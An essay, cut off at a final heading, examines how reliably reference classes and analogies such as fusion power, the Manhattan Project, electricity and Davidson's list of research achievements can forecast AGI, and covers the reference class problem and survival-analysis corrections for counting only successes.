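# How reliable are comparisons with other hard scientific goals for forecasting AI?

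## What it means to forecast AI by comparison

Forecasting AI by comparison means using the outcomes of other hard goals to estimate whether or when some future achievement in artificial intelligence will arrive. The usual comparison cases are controlled flight, the atomic bomb, fusion power, famous mathematical conjectures and the evolution of the brain. The target, or the event being forecast, is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. The comparisons range from passing remarks to statistical models built on data sets.

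In a passing remark in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, Chambers (2026) expects AGI to be "like nuclear fusion", always a few years off. That could be a claim about calendar time, the amount of work required, the chance that anyone ever succeeds, or the number of problems still unsolved. Even for fusion, one of these claims can be true when another is false.

Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* looks for the origin of the old joke about when fusion power will arrive. It cites a researcher's account from the 1960s that put fusion power 50 years away and a 1986 conference panel that put it 25 to 30 years away. Both forecasts point to the 2010s, so the predicted date hardly changed between them, and that decade ended without a fusion power plant.

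Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, blames the delay mostly on money. Budgets surged after the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed when energy prices fell in the late 1980s, and for twenty years nobody paid for enough work to solve the remaining problems. Paz-Soldan directs Columbia University's fusion research centre and is arguing for more funding, so the account is not neutral. Still, it points to a distinction that the joke in the title obscures, between how difficult a goal is and how long it takes. If a goal needs 10,000 researcher-years of work, two hundred researchers will take 50 years and two thousand will take five, provided the work divides up neatly, which it rarely does. An observer who knows only how long a goal has taken therefore can't tell whether it was hard or neglected.

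Whether a goal can be reached at all is a separate question. Fusion happens in every star, and engineers can say what stops them from copying it. They have to keep plasma at 100 million degrees or more for long periods, and they lack the materials and tools to do so. AGI has no agreed definition or list of obstacles, as World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) points out. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The post claimed that language models had made no progress on any of them, which is no longer tenable. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to work out the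 goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9 percent when the test software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Even with a list of six problems, nobody can forecast a date without knowing how fast problems of that kind get solved.

### Kahneman's textbook

The standard vocabulary for this kind of forecasting goes back to a school textbook project that overran. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

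He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as the rest, but he said that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished. He could recall none of the others taking less than seven years or more than ten, and he rated this team a little below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

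Fox made his two forecasts in different ways. His private estimate took the inside view, which starts from the details of the project, here the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. His second answer took the outside view, which sets those details aside and starts from the record of similar cases. Similar cases form a reference class when a forecaster treats them as a sample from which the present case could have come. The base rate is how often or how fast members of that class succeeded. Here, 40 percent failed and the others took seven to ten years.

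*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, explains why planners can be misled by details they know well. A plan succeeds on time only if nothing goes wrong, and many things can. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The planner finds each mishap unlikely and leaves it out. The record of past projects already reflects the effects of such mishaps, including those that nobody could have named in advance.

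Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the details away. Their procedure starts from the average of the class and moves toward the expert's own estimate, by an amount that depends on how well such experts usually predict:

forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

The factor ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. He believes he can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. That gives a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so he should forecast 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If he had no ability to predict sales, he should forecast 4,000. This method is hard to apply to AI because hardly anyone has a long enough record of predicting breakthroughs to know their ρ.

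The textbook story illustrates the outside view well but is weak evidence for it. Fox was recalling cases from memory, and Kahneman himself calls the outside view's accuracy in that case a fluke that should not count in the method's favour. The 1977 procedure was also a suggestion that nobody had yet tested systematically.

### A sample and a single case

Transport planners have the data on past projects that Fox lacked. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 revision of official guidance, draws on 355 rail projects and 977 road projects from around the world. Seven in ten of the rail projects went over budget. The average overrun was 30 percent, half of the projects overran by more than 19 percent, and a fifth by more than 60 percent. A planner can use these figures to forecast the cost of a new railway. Adding 19 percent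 to the estimate leaves an even chance of overspending, and adding 60 percent cuts that chance to one in five.

This works because the cases are numerous and alike, and because someone measured the same thing in each. According to the UK guidance, twenty or thirty similar projects are enough to be useful. Still, the result depends on which projects are in the sample. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, had fewer rail projects, and on those figures a planner who accepted an even chance of overspending had to add 40 percent to the budget, about twice as much.

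The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, is a single case, so a forecaster can reason from it to AI only by analogy, that is, by arguing that the two are alike in some respect and that what held for one will hold for the other. What the analogy can be used to forecast depends on which respect is chosen. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use it for the scale of spending. At its peak the bomb project cost 0.4 percent of US economic output, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025, and the Apollo moon programme cost about twice that share. They calculate how much computing the Apollo-sized sum would buy at current chip prices, check the result against trends in chip sales, and conclude that a national project could train a model with roughly 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 by the end of 2027. The calculation does not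 use the time it took to build the bomb. The executive order in the Federal Register that launched the US government's Genesis Mission in November 2025 makes a vaguer comparison, describing an AI effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which gives forecasters no way to estimate a date.

An analogy can still reveal a mechanism or show that something is possible, but it cannot supply a base rate, because one success out of one selected case would give a rate of 100 percent for anything.

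People often blur analogies and reference classes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, describes analogy as like a reference class "but with lower standards", and complains that people now use "outside view" for analogies, trend extrapolation, deference to experts and the feeling that something sounds too weird to happen. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class at all, and the rest get a respectability they haven't earned. He proposed dropping the term. One reviewer of the post thought this went too far, since reasoning from patterns differs from reasoning about mechanisms and the old terms mark the difference well enough. They can both be right, because "outside view" is a usable term as long as anyone who claims to take one can list the cases it is based on.

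### Fixing the target

Kahneman asked the team specifically when they would submit a completed draft. It took them eight years. If he had asked when Israeli schools would be using the course, the answer would have been never, and the right reference class would have been courses that ministries adopt, not manuscripts that teams complete. In an interview with Walker, *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, he said that asking such a precise question was one of the few things he had done correctly that day.

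Forecasts about AI are more prone to using the wrong comparison cases, because "AI" can refer to many different events. One is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in 2025. That target has a fixed test and a jury, so earlier contests between machines and people are natural comparison cases. The spread of AI through the economy is closer to the spread of electric power or the computer, where much of the delay came after the invention, while firms rebuilt their factories and retrained their staff. AGI, in the sense of software that matches people at virtually any cognitive task, is somewhere between the two, and its comparison cases are large research goals. A forecaster who applies the base rate from one of these groups to another can be off by decades even if the calculation is correct.

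The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. When asked about machines outperforming people at every task, they put the 50 percent date about 70 years earlier. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Most of the gap probably comes from how people interpret the question rather than from their beliefs about technology.

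As of December 2026, people disagree about how near AGI is partly because they define it differently. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such predictions, compares several. The investor Nathan Benaich closed the *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027" but gave no definition. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as they do. Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. Others say AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so in September 2026, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same, but the AGI Society noted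 that neither offered a test. When Huang made a similar claim earlier in the year, he meant an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reported that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, which amounts to denying that AGI exists under a stricter definition like the panel's.

### A goal with no past instances

The outside view is attractive for forecasting rail costs because so many railways have been built. No one has built an AGI before, so there are no past development times to compare. Kokotajlo opens with an exchange in which someone argues that, since no one has ever seen AGI arrive, we have only outside-view considerations to go on. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, because the outside view would work far better if there had been many arrivals to learn from.

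Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the method, wrote that some forecasts are "essentially unique". One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, which is about as close to AGI as anything in their report. They thought an expert making such a forecast could rely only on the details of the case. In 2023 Kahneman told Walker that forecasting AI's development "makes very little sense". Flyvbjerg, who turned the idea into a working tool for planners, concedes that precedents for new and unfamiliar technologies are harder to find, but he thinks projects involving them are the most likely to benefit from an outside view.

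The 1977 report describes a way to find precedents even when cases seem too different to compare: compare them on a different quantity. A planner can learn little about the cost of a new drug from the cost of a new aircraft, but the percentage by which each exceeded its budget may be comparable, because both percentages depend on how realistic planners tend to be. For AI, this means replacing "how long does AGI take?" with a question for which there are past cases, such as how often researchers reach an ambitious technical goal in a given year of trying. The researcher Tom Davidson later took roughly this approach. Its drawback is that somebody has to decide which goals are enough like AGI to count.

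## Choosing the reference class, and the dispute over whether any fits

AGI is a goal of a research field, a piece of software, a technology that would change nearly every kind of work, and something whose arrival people have predicted too early. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and the members of those classes succeeded at different rates and speeds. A forecaster who wants a base rate has to choose a class, and more data will not settle the choice, because knowing how the members of a class fared does not establish whether AGI belongs with them.

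Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and swims every day will live to 85. Records of women her age give one figure, records of smokers a lower one, and records of daily swimmers a higher one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is sensible for an insurer with millions of records, but each added detail shrinks the class until the woman is its only member. With AGI this happens almost at once. Rail planners face a milder form of the problem. One sample of past railways led to a budget increase of 19 percent and another to an increase of 40 percent, for the same even chance of overspending.

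Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem. Philosophers usually raise it as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class, but he finds versions of it in the rival accounts as well. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, the problem disappears, but so does any reason to let those beliefs guide action. If beliefs have to be based on evidence, someone has to decide which evidence to use, and that again means choosing a reference class.

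Hájek thinks that treating every probability as conditional solves part of the puzzle. The chance of AGI by 2040 given that it is a research goal, and the chance given that it is an economic revolution, are then separate quantities, so both figures can be correct. This leaves the practical question of which one to act on.

Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat a probability as their degree of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan replies that the doctor still has to decide which objective facts should constrain that belief. Forecasters of AGI face the same decision, with far fewer comparable cases to draw on.

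Four answers to the question of which reference class fits AI have shaped the debate. Three are particular classes, and the fourth is that none fits.

### Goals that a research field is trying to reach

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) places AGI among ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is openly trying to build. Such fields have a very good record in physics, chemistry, medicine, transport and communication. Experts regard AGI as possible in principle, and several well-funded organisations are trying to build it. Davidson concludes that it would be a mistake to give AI research almost no chance of achieving one of its central aims in a hundred years of sustained effort.

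This is probably the best of the proposed classes for forecasting when AGI will be built, because organised effort plausibly brings a goal closer. But the class includes only "feasible" goals, and whether a goal is feasible may be clear only in hindsight. Alchemists, for example, had wealthy patrons and spent centuries trying to turn base metals into gold. We would exclude that goal today because chemists later learned that no chemical process can achieve it, but an observer in 1600 had no such reason to exclude it. Davidson also concedes that AGI may be unusually ambitious even compared with the other goals in this class.

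He listed several reference classes, estimated from each how likely success is in a year of trying, and weighted the estimates by how relevant each class seemed. Besides research goals, he used technologies that transformed work and society, transformative technologies that scientists are currently trying to build, and notable mathematical conjectures. He rated research goals the most informative and conjectures the least, but the conjectures had the best data because the research group AI Impacts had recorded how long a set of them took to resolve. Anyone who looks for comparison cases is likely to face the same trade-off between good data and resemblance to AGI.

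Davidson says he chose these four classes because he could get a usable constraint from each, and he does not present them as the most relevant ones. His reviewers suggested others. Even within the class of research goals, his figures for the chance of success in the first year run from a lower bound of 1 in 3,000 to an optimistic 1 in 50, so people who agree on a class can still disagree on the base rate. The result therefore depends heavily on a subjective choice, as Epoch AI pointed out in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report.

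### Electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats the invention of methods, the development of products, and adoption by firms and households as separate stages. Invention can be quick, but they expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, because organisations change slowly and safety-critical fields such as medicine have good reasons to be cautious.

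The history of the electric motor supports them. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but at the turn of the century electric motors drove only about a twentieth of the machinery in American factories. Many owners who did switch replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large savings came later, when each machine got its own motor and engineers could arrange the factory around the flow of work. That required new buildings and new habits as well as new motors.

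The comparison is therefore about adoption and has little bearing on when somebody will build AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor would not see this as a defect. In a follow-up article in May 2025, they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because crossing a capability threshold would not have sudden effects.

The case against them is that AGI would remove the cause of the delay. Factory owners had to work out what to do with motors. Software that can do any cognitive task could redesign the workplace, write the manuals and do much of the office work. It would also reach users over networks that already exist. Regulation, liability and distrust would still slow adoption, but nobody can tell from the history of the motor by how much. Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues, and the five agreed that a strong form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would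 not be a normal technology. Much of the dispute over whether AI is like electricity is therefore about which kind of AI each side means.

### Jumps in the growth of the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson chooses comparison cases by the size of their effect on the economy. If machines could do nearly all human work, the economy might change as much as it did when people took up farming or when they industrialised. On this view, the effects of ordinary inventions are too small to be informative.

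In a paper from 2000, Hanson fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 246 times faster at the first transition and 144 times faster at the second. If a third transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson also noticed that output had grown by a factor of a few hundred within each era. Output has already grown by roughly that much in the industrial era, which he took as a weak sign that another transition could come within a century.

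The comparison is useful against the assumption that growth of a few percent a year is a law of nature. But the reference class has two members, the output figures for the distant past are reconstructions, and the pattern does not identify what would cause the next jump. Hanson thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause, but that depends on a separate argument about what machines could do, which the growth series cannot support. One later reviewer of *Taboo “Outside View”* thought that calling this model an outside view had made the reasoning sound stronger than it was.

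### Yudkowsky's test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks no adequate class exists. In a 2021 comment on Kokotajlo's proposal, he gave a test for whether an inference uses a reference class. If the target differs from the cases in the class more than those cases differ from one another, the inference is an analogy. It may still be a good analogy, but the good record of reference classes is not evidence that it is reliable.

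His reason is that in the experiments where the outside view did well, people were predicting a new case of the same kind as the past ones. Someone predicting how late they will finish their Christmas shopping can look at how late they finished in previous years. A superforecaster may extend a twenty-year linear trend by five years and then adjust the result. Neither method is like picking five historical events that all turned out the same way and concluding that AGI will too.

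Another commenter replied that the difference is one of degree, since even the Christmas shopper has to decide whether to count the last ten years or every year of adult life, and whether this year is comparable to either set. That is correct, but the shopper's choices rarely change the answer by more than a few days, while choosing fusion rather than the atomic bomb as the comparison can change a forecast of AGI by half a century.

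The test is easiest to judge on real cases. Flight, the fission bomb and the moon landing are the three triumphs people most often compare with AGI. The table compares them on features that could affect how long a goal takes.

| | Controlled flight | Fission bomb | Moon landing | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence beforehand that it was possible | Birds | Laboratory measurements of uranium fission | Known mechanics and working rockets | The human brain |
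| Who paid for the successful effort | Two bicycle makers | US government | US government | So far, mostly private companies |
| Agreed sign of success | A piloted, controlled flight | A nuclear explosion | People on the Moon and safely home | None |
| Could partial success speed up the remaining research? | Very little | Very little | Very little | Yes, if AI systems can do AI research |

AGI fits the class well enough on the first two rows. The class already contains enormous differences in money and organisation, since the Wright brothers paid for their aeroplane from the profits of a bicycle shop and the Apollo programme cost the US government billions of dollars. The evidence that AGI is possible, like the evidence for flight, is a working example in nature that engineers could not simply copy.

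In the last two rows, however, the three historical cases agree with one another and AGI differs from them. An AI system that can write code and run experiments may shorten the remaining work, and therefore the time it takes, whereas no early aeroplane helped to design the next one. AGI also lacks an agreed finish line, and a forecaster can't count the years to an event that people would date differently. AGI fails the test on these features, so the historical cases are only analogies for it. They can still support narrower claims, such as that a natural example of something is good evidence that it is possible.

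The test still depends on judgment, because a forecaster who thought money and organisation mattered most could reach the opposite conclusion. Someone can also make AGI pass the test by adding the polio vaccine, the Panama Canal and the sequencing of the human genome to the class, since AGI no longer stands out among cases so unlike one another. But those goals took such different lengths of time that the base rate then rules out very little. Davidson's class of research goals is similarly loose, which helps to explain why his figures for it are so far apart.

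Yudkowsky instead recommends looking at the causes at work in what is being forecast. Where those causes are changing drastically, he thinks that past statistics will mislead and that precise forecasts from the details will also fail. He therefore recommends a "weak inside view", which means identifying the largest changes and describing their consequences in words, without dates or percentages. Critics asked whether this approach had ever done better than chance. They wanted a list of past questions, with what each style of reasoning implied at the time and who turned out to be right. That is a reasonable demand, and it also applies to people who use reference classes.

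Many people who need a view about AI, such as those in ministries and newsrooms, cannot examine how it works, just as a school pupil cannot count the protons in a gold atom and has to take the number 79 from a textbook. Telling them to study the mechanism does not help much. A rough comparison with other scientific goals may be the best evidence they can check.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls the usual result of these disagreements "reference class tennis". A sceptic about AGI cites the long wait for fusion power. An optimist replies with the atomic bomb, which came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and the sceptic responds with the search for a cure for cancer. Their facts may all be right, but neither has given the other a reason to change reference classes.

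An early example is a 2012 argument between Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could be built like Google Maps, as a tool that works out a plan and shows it to a person who decides what to do. He pointed out that software developers had repeatedly made complicated programs understandable through good interfaces. Yudkowsky answered that a route planner and a restaurant guide are far more like each other than either is like an artificial mind, and that plenty of software does not give advice. He complained that everyone had a favourite comparison: Hanson used the farming and industrial revolutions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used technologies that improve exponentially, such as computer chips, and someone else used biological evolution and expected a future as violent as nature.

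Yudkowsky defines the game by three features. Each participant prefers a different reference class, the case at hand resembles the examples less than they resemble one another, and the person who names a class uses it to end the discussion. The third feature concerns conduct more than logic, but it causes much of the harm. "It always takes longer than they think" is a fair opening remark, but it becomes unfair when the speaker treats any reply about the particular case as naive.

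One reader objected that, under this definition, anyone who uses a reference class correctly is not playing, so the phrase can only be an accusation. The same reader noted that refusing to play also depends on a classification. Insisting that AGI must be judged on its details puts it among the things for which similar past cases are a poor guide, and that claim also needs evidence.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had a more practical reply. Good forecasters seem to have benefited from base rates in the tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock organised, even though the questions there also fit many reference classes. To forecast whether a government will fall within a year, for example, someone could look at coups in that country, coups in the region, governments with that level of debt or governments in their third year. No rule determines which to use. Garfinkel therefore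 counts the forecasters' apparent success as at least a little evidence that people can handle the choice, though he accepts that the problem may be much worse on other subjects.

The problem of choosing a reference class is probably worse for AGI than for forecasting tournaments. Tournament questions close within months or a few years, and forecasters answer hundreds of them, so they learn which kinds of class work well. The candidate classes also tend to be similar, such as two ways of counting coups. For AGI, they range from mathematical conjectures to the Neolithic revolution, and forecasts can't be scored until it is too late for them to be useful. Garfinkel's reply does show that base rates can be useful even when there are several classes to choose from, but how far it applies to AGI is still an open question.

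Garfinkel's own best example uses a different kind of reference class. Some people had argued that AGI would arrive early because AI had reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level intelligence should follow when computers match the human brain. Garfinkel looked at earlier occasions when well-informed people thought machines had reached insect-level intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 1998, placed the achievement in the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children*, thought it was recent. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, built a research programme in the 1990s around getting from insect-level to human-level intelligence.

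So experts had been forming this impression for decades, and it was a poor sign that human-level AI was near. The comparison works because it is between claims about AI, which resemble one another far more than AGI resembles an aeroplane. It helps us judge how much to trust one argument about when AGI will arrive, though it doesn't give a date.

### Dropping the term "outside view"

Kokotajlo drew a different lesson from the same confusion. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, he says he loves reference classes and complains more about what people do under their name. He lists the methods he has heard people call outside views and those he has heard them call inside views. One model, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines, is on both lists, so calling a forecast an outside view does not tell a listener what the forecaster did.

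Kokotajlo thinks the vagueness of the term "outside view" also hides bad habits. Someone who feels that projects usually take longer than expected may double an estimate and call this a correction from the outside view. The original research used records of past cases to set the size of the correction, but this forecaster relies on a hunch and ignores any biases that point the other way. Others average a few outside views with an inside view, using weights chosen by feel, because they believe Tetlock's research recommends this. Kokotajlo, who had studied that research closely, says it doesn't. He would rather people named the specific method they used.

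Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because people would start calling their favourite analogy "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo answered that the longer term at least prompts people to ask which class and why that one. Garfinkel did not want a ban and preferred to argue directly against giving such reasoning too much weight. He also liked the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there are always several. Kokotajlo later told a critical reviewer that a milder version of his advice would also be sensible, and that their disagreement was about whether the ban had helped or harmed real conversations. Neither had more than anecdotes as evidence. Garfinkel's change of article is easy to make and deals with the worst of the problem, because anyone who says "an outside view" admits that there are others.

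### Working rules

The easiest abuse to prevent is choosing a reference class because it gives the answer the forecaster wants. Forecasters should write down several classes before looking up any base rates, and include at least one that a person with the opposite view would have picked. Even then the choice isn't blind, because forecasters already know that the moon landing succeeded and that fusion power has not arrived. It helps to define each class by a written criterion, such as goals that at least a hundred researchers worked on for ten years, and to have someone else find the goals that meet it.

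For each class, the forecaster should also name the feature its members share with AGI and explain why that feature would make a goal take more or less time. Organised research effort is clearly such a feature. The size of a technology's effect on society is more doubtful. Davidson thinks it bears on difficulty, but Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, and its effect was enormous. The feature also has to suit what is being forecast, as the slow rebuilding of factories suits a forecast of adoption.

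Davidson also tests an estimate by applying the same reasoning to the other members of the class, a check more people should use. Suppose scientists are now trying to build ten technologies as transformative as AGI, and a forecaster gives AGI a 1 percent chance a year merely because it is one of them. The forecaster should then give the other nine the same chance, and expect the ten together to produce about one transformative technology every decade. A forecaster who thinks that rate is too high has to lower the figure for AGI as well, or explain what sets it apart.

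The last rule is to report the result from every class, along with the weights behind any average. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8 percent, and he published it with a range of 1 to 18 percent from other inputs he found plausible. Two philosophers who reviewed the report thought the range should be wider because the report relied on many judgment calls. Even a wide spread is useful, because it affects how much a forecaster should revise the estimate after failures. When the plausible classes all imply a similar difficulty, a few decades of failure are little reason to revise it. When they imply very different difficulties, as they do for AGI, the forecaster should be less confident in the starting estimate and lower it more for each further year without success.

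## Collecting cases without counting only the successes

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster has to find the cases that belong to it and date them. Davidson used four classes to estimate a first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, before anyone has seen a failure. The evidence behind the four classes is very uneven.

| Class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson thought it |
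|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a research field | 11 achievements, median 75 years | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Two assumed cases | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten assumed candidates | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
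| Notable mathematical conjectures | Dates of posing and solution | About 1/170 | Least |

He favoured a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

There were hardly any transformative inventions to collect. Davidson assumes that two developments in history changed work and society as much as AGI might, and that the chance of another at any given time is proportional to the pace of technological progress. The result is only an upper limit on the chance of AGI, because AGI must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind. He concedes that there may have been no comparable developments.

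The figures for 2020 rest on guesses about the future, whereas the achievements and the conjectures have dates that can be checked. Davidson expects fewer than half of one of the ten transformative technologies in his check to arrive in a decade. Half a success works out to a chance of 1 in 200 a year for each technology, although his table lists 1 in 100. His stricter assumption of a quarter of a success gives 1 in 400, but he lists 1 in 300. These discrepancies matter little because he puts very little weight on the precise numbers.

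### Eleven successes and no failures

The achievements are in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's report.

| Achievement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, first bomb | 15 |
| Understanding DNA | 1927, its role unknown | 1957, its relation to RNA and proteins known | 30 |
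| Antibiotics | 1900, mostly folk remedies | 1962, most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900, no sustained, controlled flight | 1969, moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, standard model complete | 75 |
| Electrification | 1880 | 1960, US and Britain electrified | 80 |
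| Periodic table | 1789, Lavoisier's list of elements | 1871, Mendeleev's table | 82 |
| Editing DNA | 1927, its role unknown | 2020, fast sequencing and gene editing | 93 |
| Solar power | 1881, first panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80% of US power | 148 |

The report gives a median of 75 years, and the supplement gives a mean of 78. Calculating from the dates gives both figures if DNA is counted twice, as it is here.

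The dates don't all measure the same thing. For steam, solar power and computing, they run from a working machine to widespread use, and for electrification they cover only adoption. A forecast of AGI needs the time from the start of research to a working machine, so these four periods start roughly where they should end. Without them, the median falls to 69 years and the mean to 61.

The other dates are debatable too. Flight took 69 years if measured from 1900 to the moon landing, but only three if the endpoint is the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903. Measuring to 1903 from 1799, when George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft, gives 104 years. Some of the achievements were never goals. No physicist in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model, the theory of the basic particles and forces, because nobody yet knew that atoms had a nucleus. According to the supplement,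 goals named in advance may succeed less often than open-ended exploration, which would make AGI harder than the list suggests.

A more serious problem is that all eleven succeeded, so using them to estimate how long ambitious research takes ignores efforts that failed or remain unfinished. Reviewers of the report suggested a class with the opposite bias: ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon, of which people have achieved only the last.

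Davidson corrected for this problem. His formula for turning durations into yearly chances gives a first-trial probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 if AGI took about as long as the achievements on the list. For his conservative estimate, he divided the lower figure by three, to 1 in 300, to account for the missing failures. He chose the factor of three by judgment, without counting failed research programmes.

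He gave two reasons for not cutting further. Experts think AGI is feasible, and researchers rarely keep up a serious effort for decades on something hopeless, so a field that has lasted is more likely to resemble the successes. But according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy report, nobody in 1956 could have known that AI research would last, because it was a new branch of computer science and might have been a fad. The estimate is therefore what a person in 1956 should have believed if told that AI would become a serious field and keep AGI as a central aim. Assuming this introduces a second selection effect, on the target itself, which also pushes the estimate up.

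### Goals that are still open

A fairer list would include goals like fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s without building a power plant. Statisticians call such a case censored, because we know only that it takes more than seventy years. Leaving out censored cases, or treating them as if they had succeeded today, makes success look faster than it is.

The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each number of years at which a goal was achieved, it calculates the share of goals still under observation that remained open. Multiplying these shares up to a given year gives the estimated chance that a goal stays open for at least that long.

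Suppose a class has five goals. Researchers reached three, after 10, 40 and 80 years, and the other two are still open after 60 and 100 years.

- At year 10 all five goals are open and researchers reach one, so the share still open is 4/5.
- At year 40 they reach one of the remaining four, so the share is 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5.
- At year 60 one of the unfinished goals drops out of the count. The share stays at 3/5, because nobody has reached that goal and nobody knows what will happen to it.
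- At year 80 two goals are left under observation and researchers reach one, so the share is 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10.

The share first falls below one half at year 80, so the estimated median is 80 years. The median of the three successes alone is 40 years. Treating the two open goals as if they had finished on the day of the count would give a median of 60 years.

Counting only the successes biases a yearly rate in the same way. If the chance of success is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of successes divided by all the years of trying, including the years spent on goals that are still open. Here that is 3 successes in 290 years, or about 1 in 97 a year. Using only the years spent on the goals that were reached gives 3 in 130, or about 1 in 43.

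This arithmetic also shows how much failure Davidson's correction allows for. His eleven achievements took 860 years in total, or one success every 78 years. Cutting that rate to a third means adding about 1,720 years of effort without a success, equivalent to roughly seventeen fields that each tried for a century and failed. We can't tell from a list of successes whether that is too many or too few, because the answer depends on what counts as a serious field.

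Adding the failures is not enough if researchers gave up on them. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that goals that drop out had the same prospects as those that stay in. That is reasonable when a goal drops out only because the forecaster stopped collecting data in 2026, but not when researchers abandon it because they have learned that it cannot work, as chemists did with alchemy. Counting alchemy as merely unfinished when they stopped would make research look more successful than it was. Davidson's model has a version of this problem, since it counts a year as a failure only if the field was still trying.

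### How long conjectures stay open

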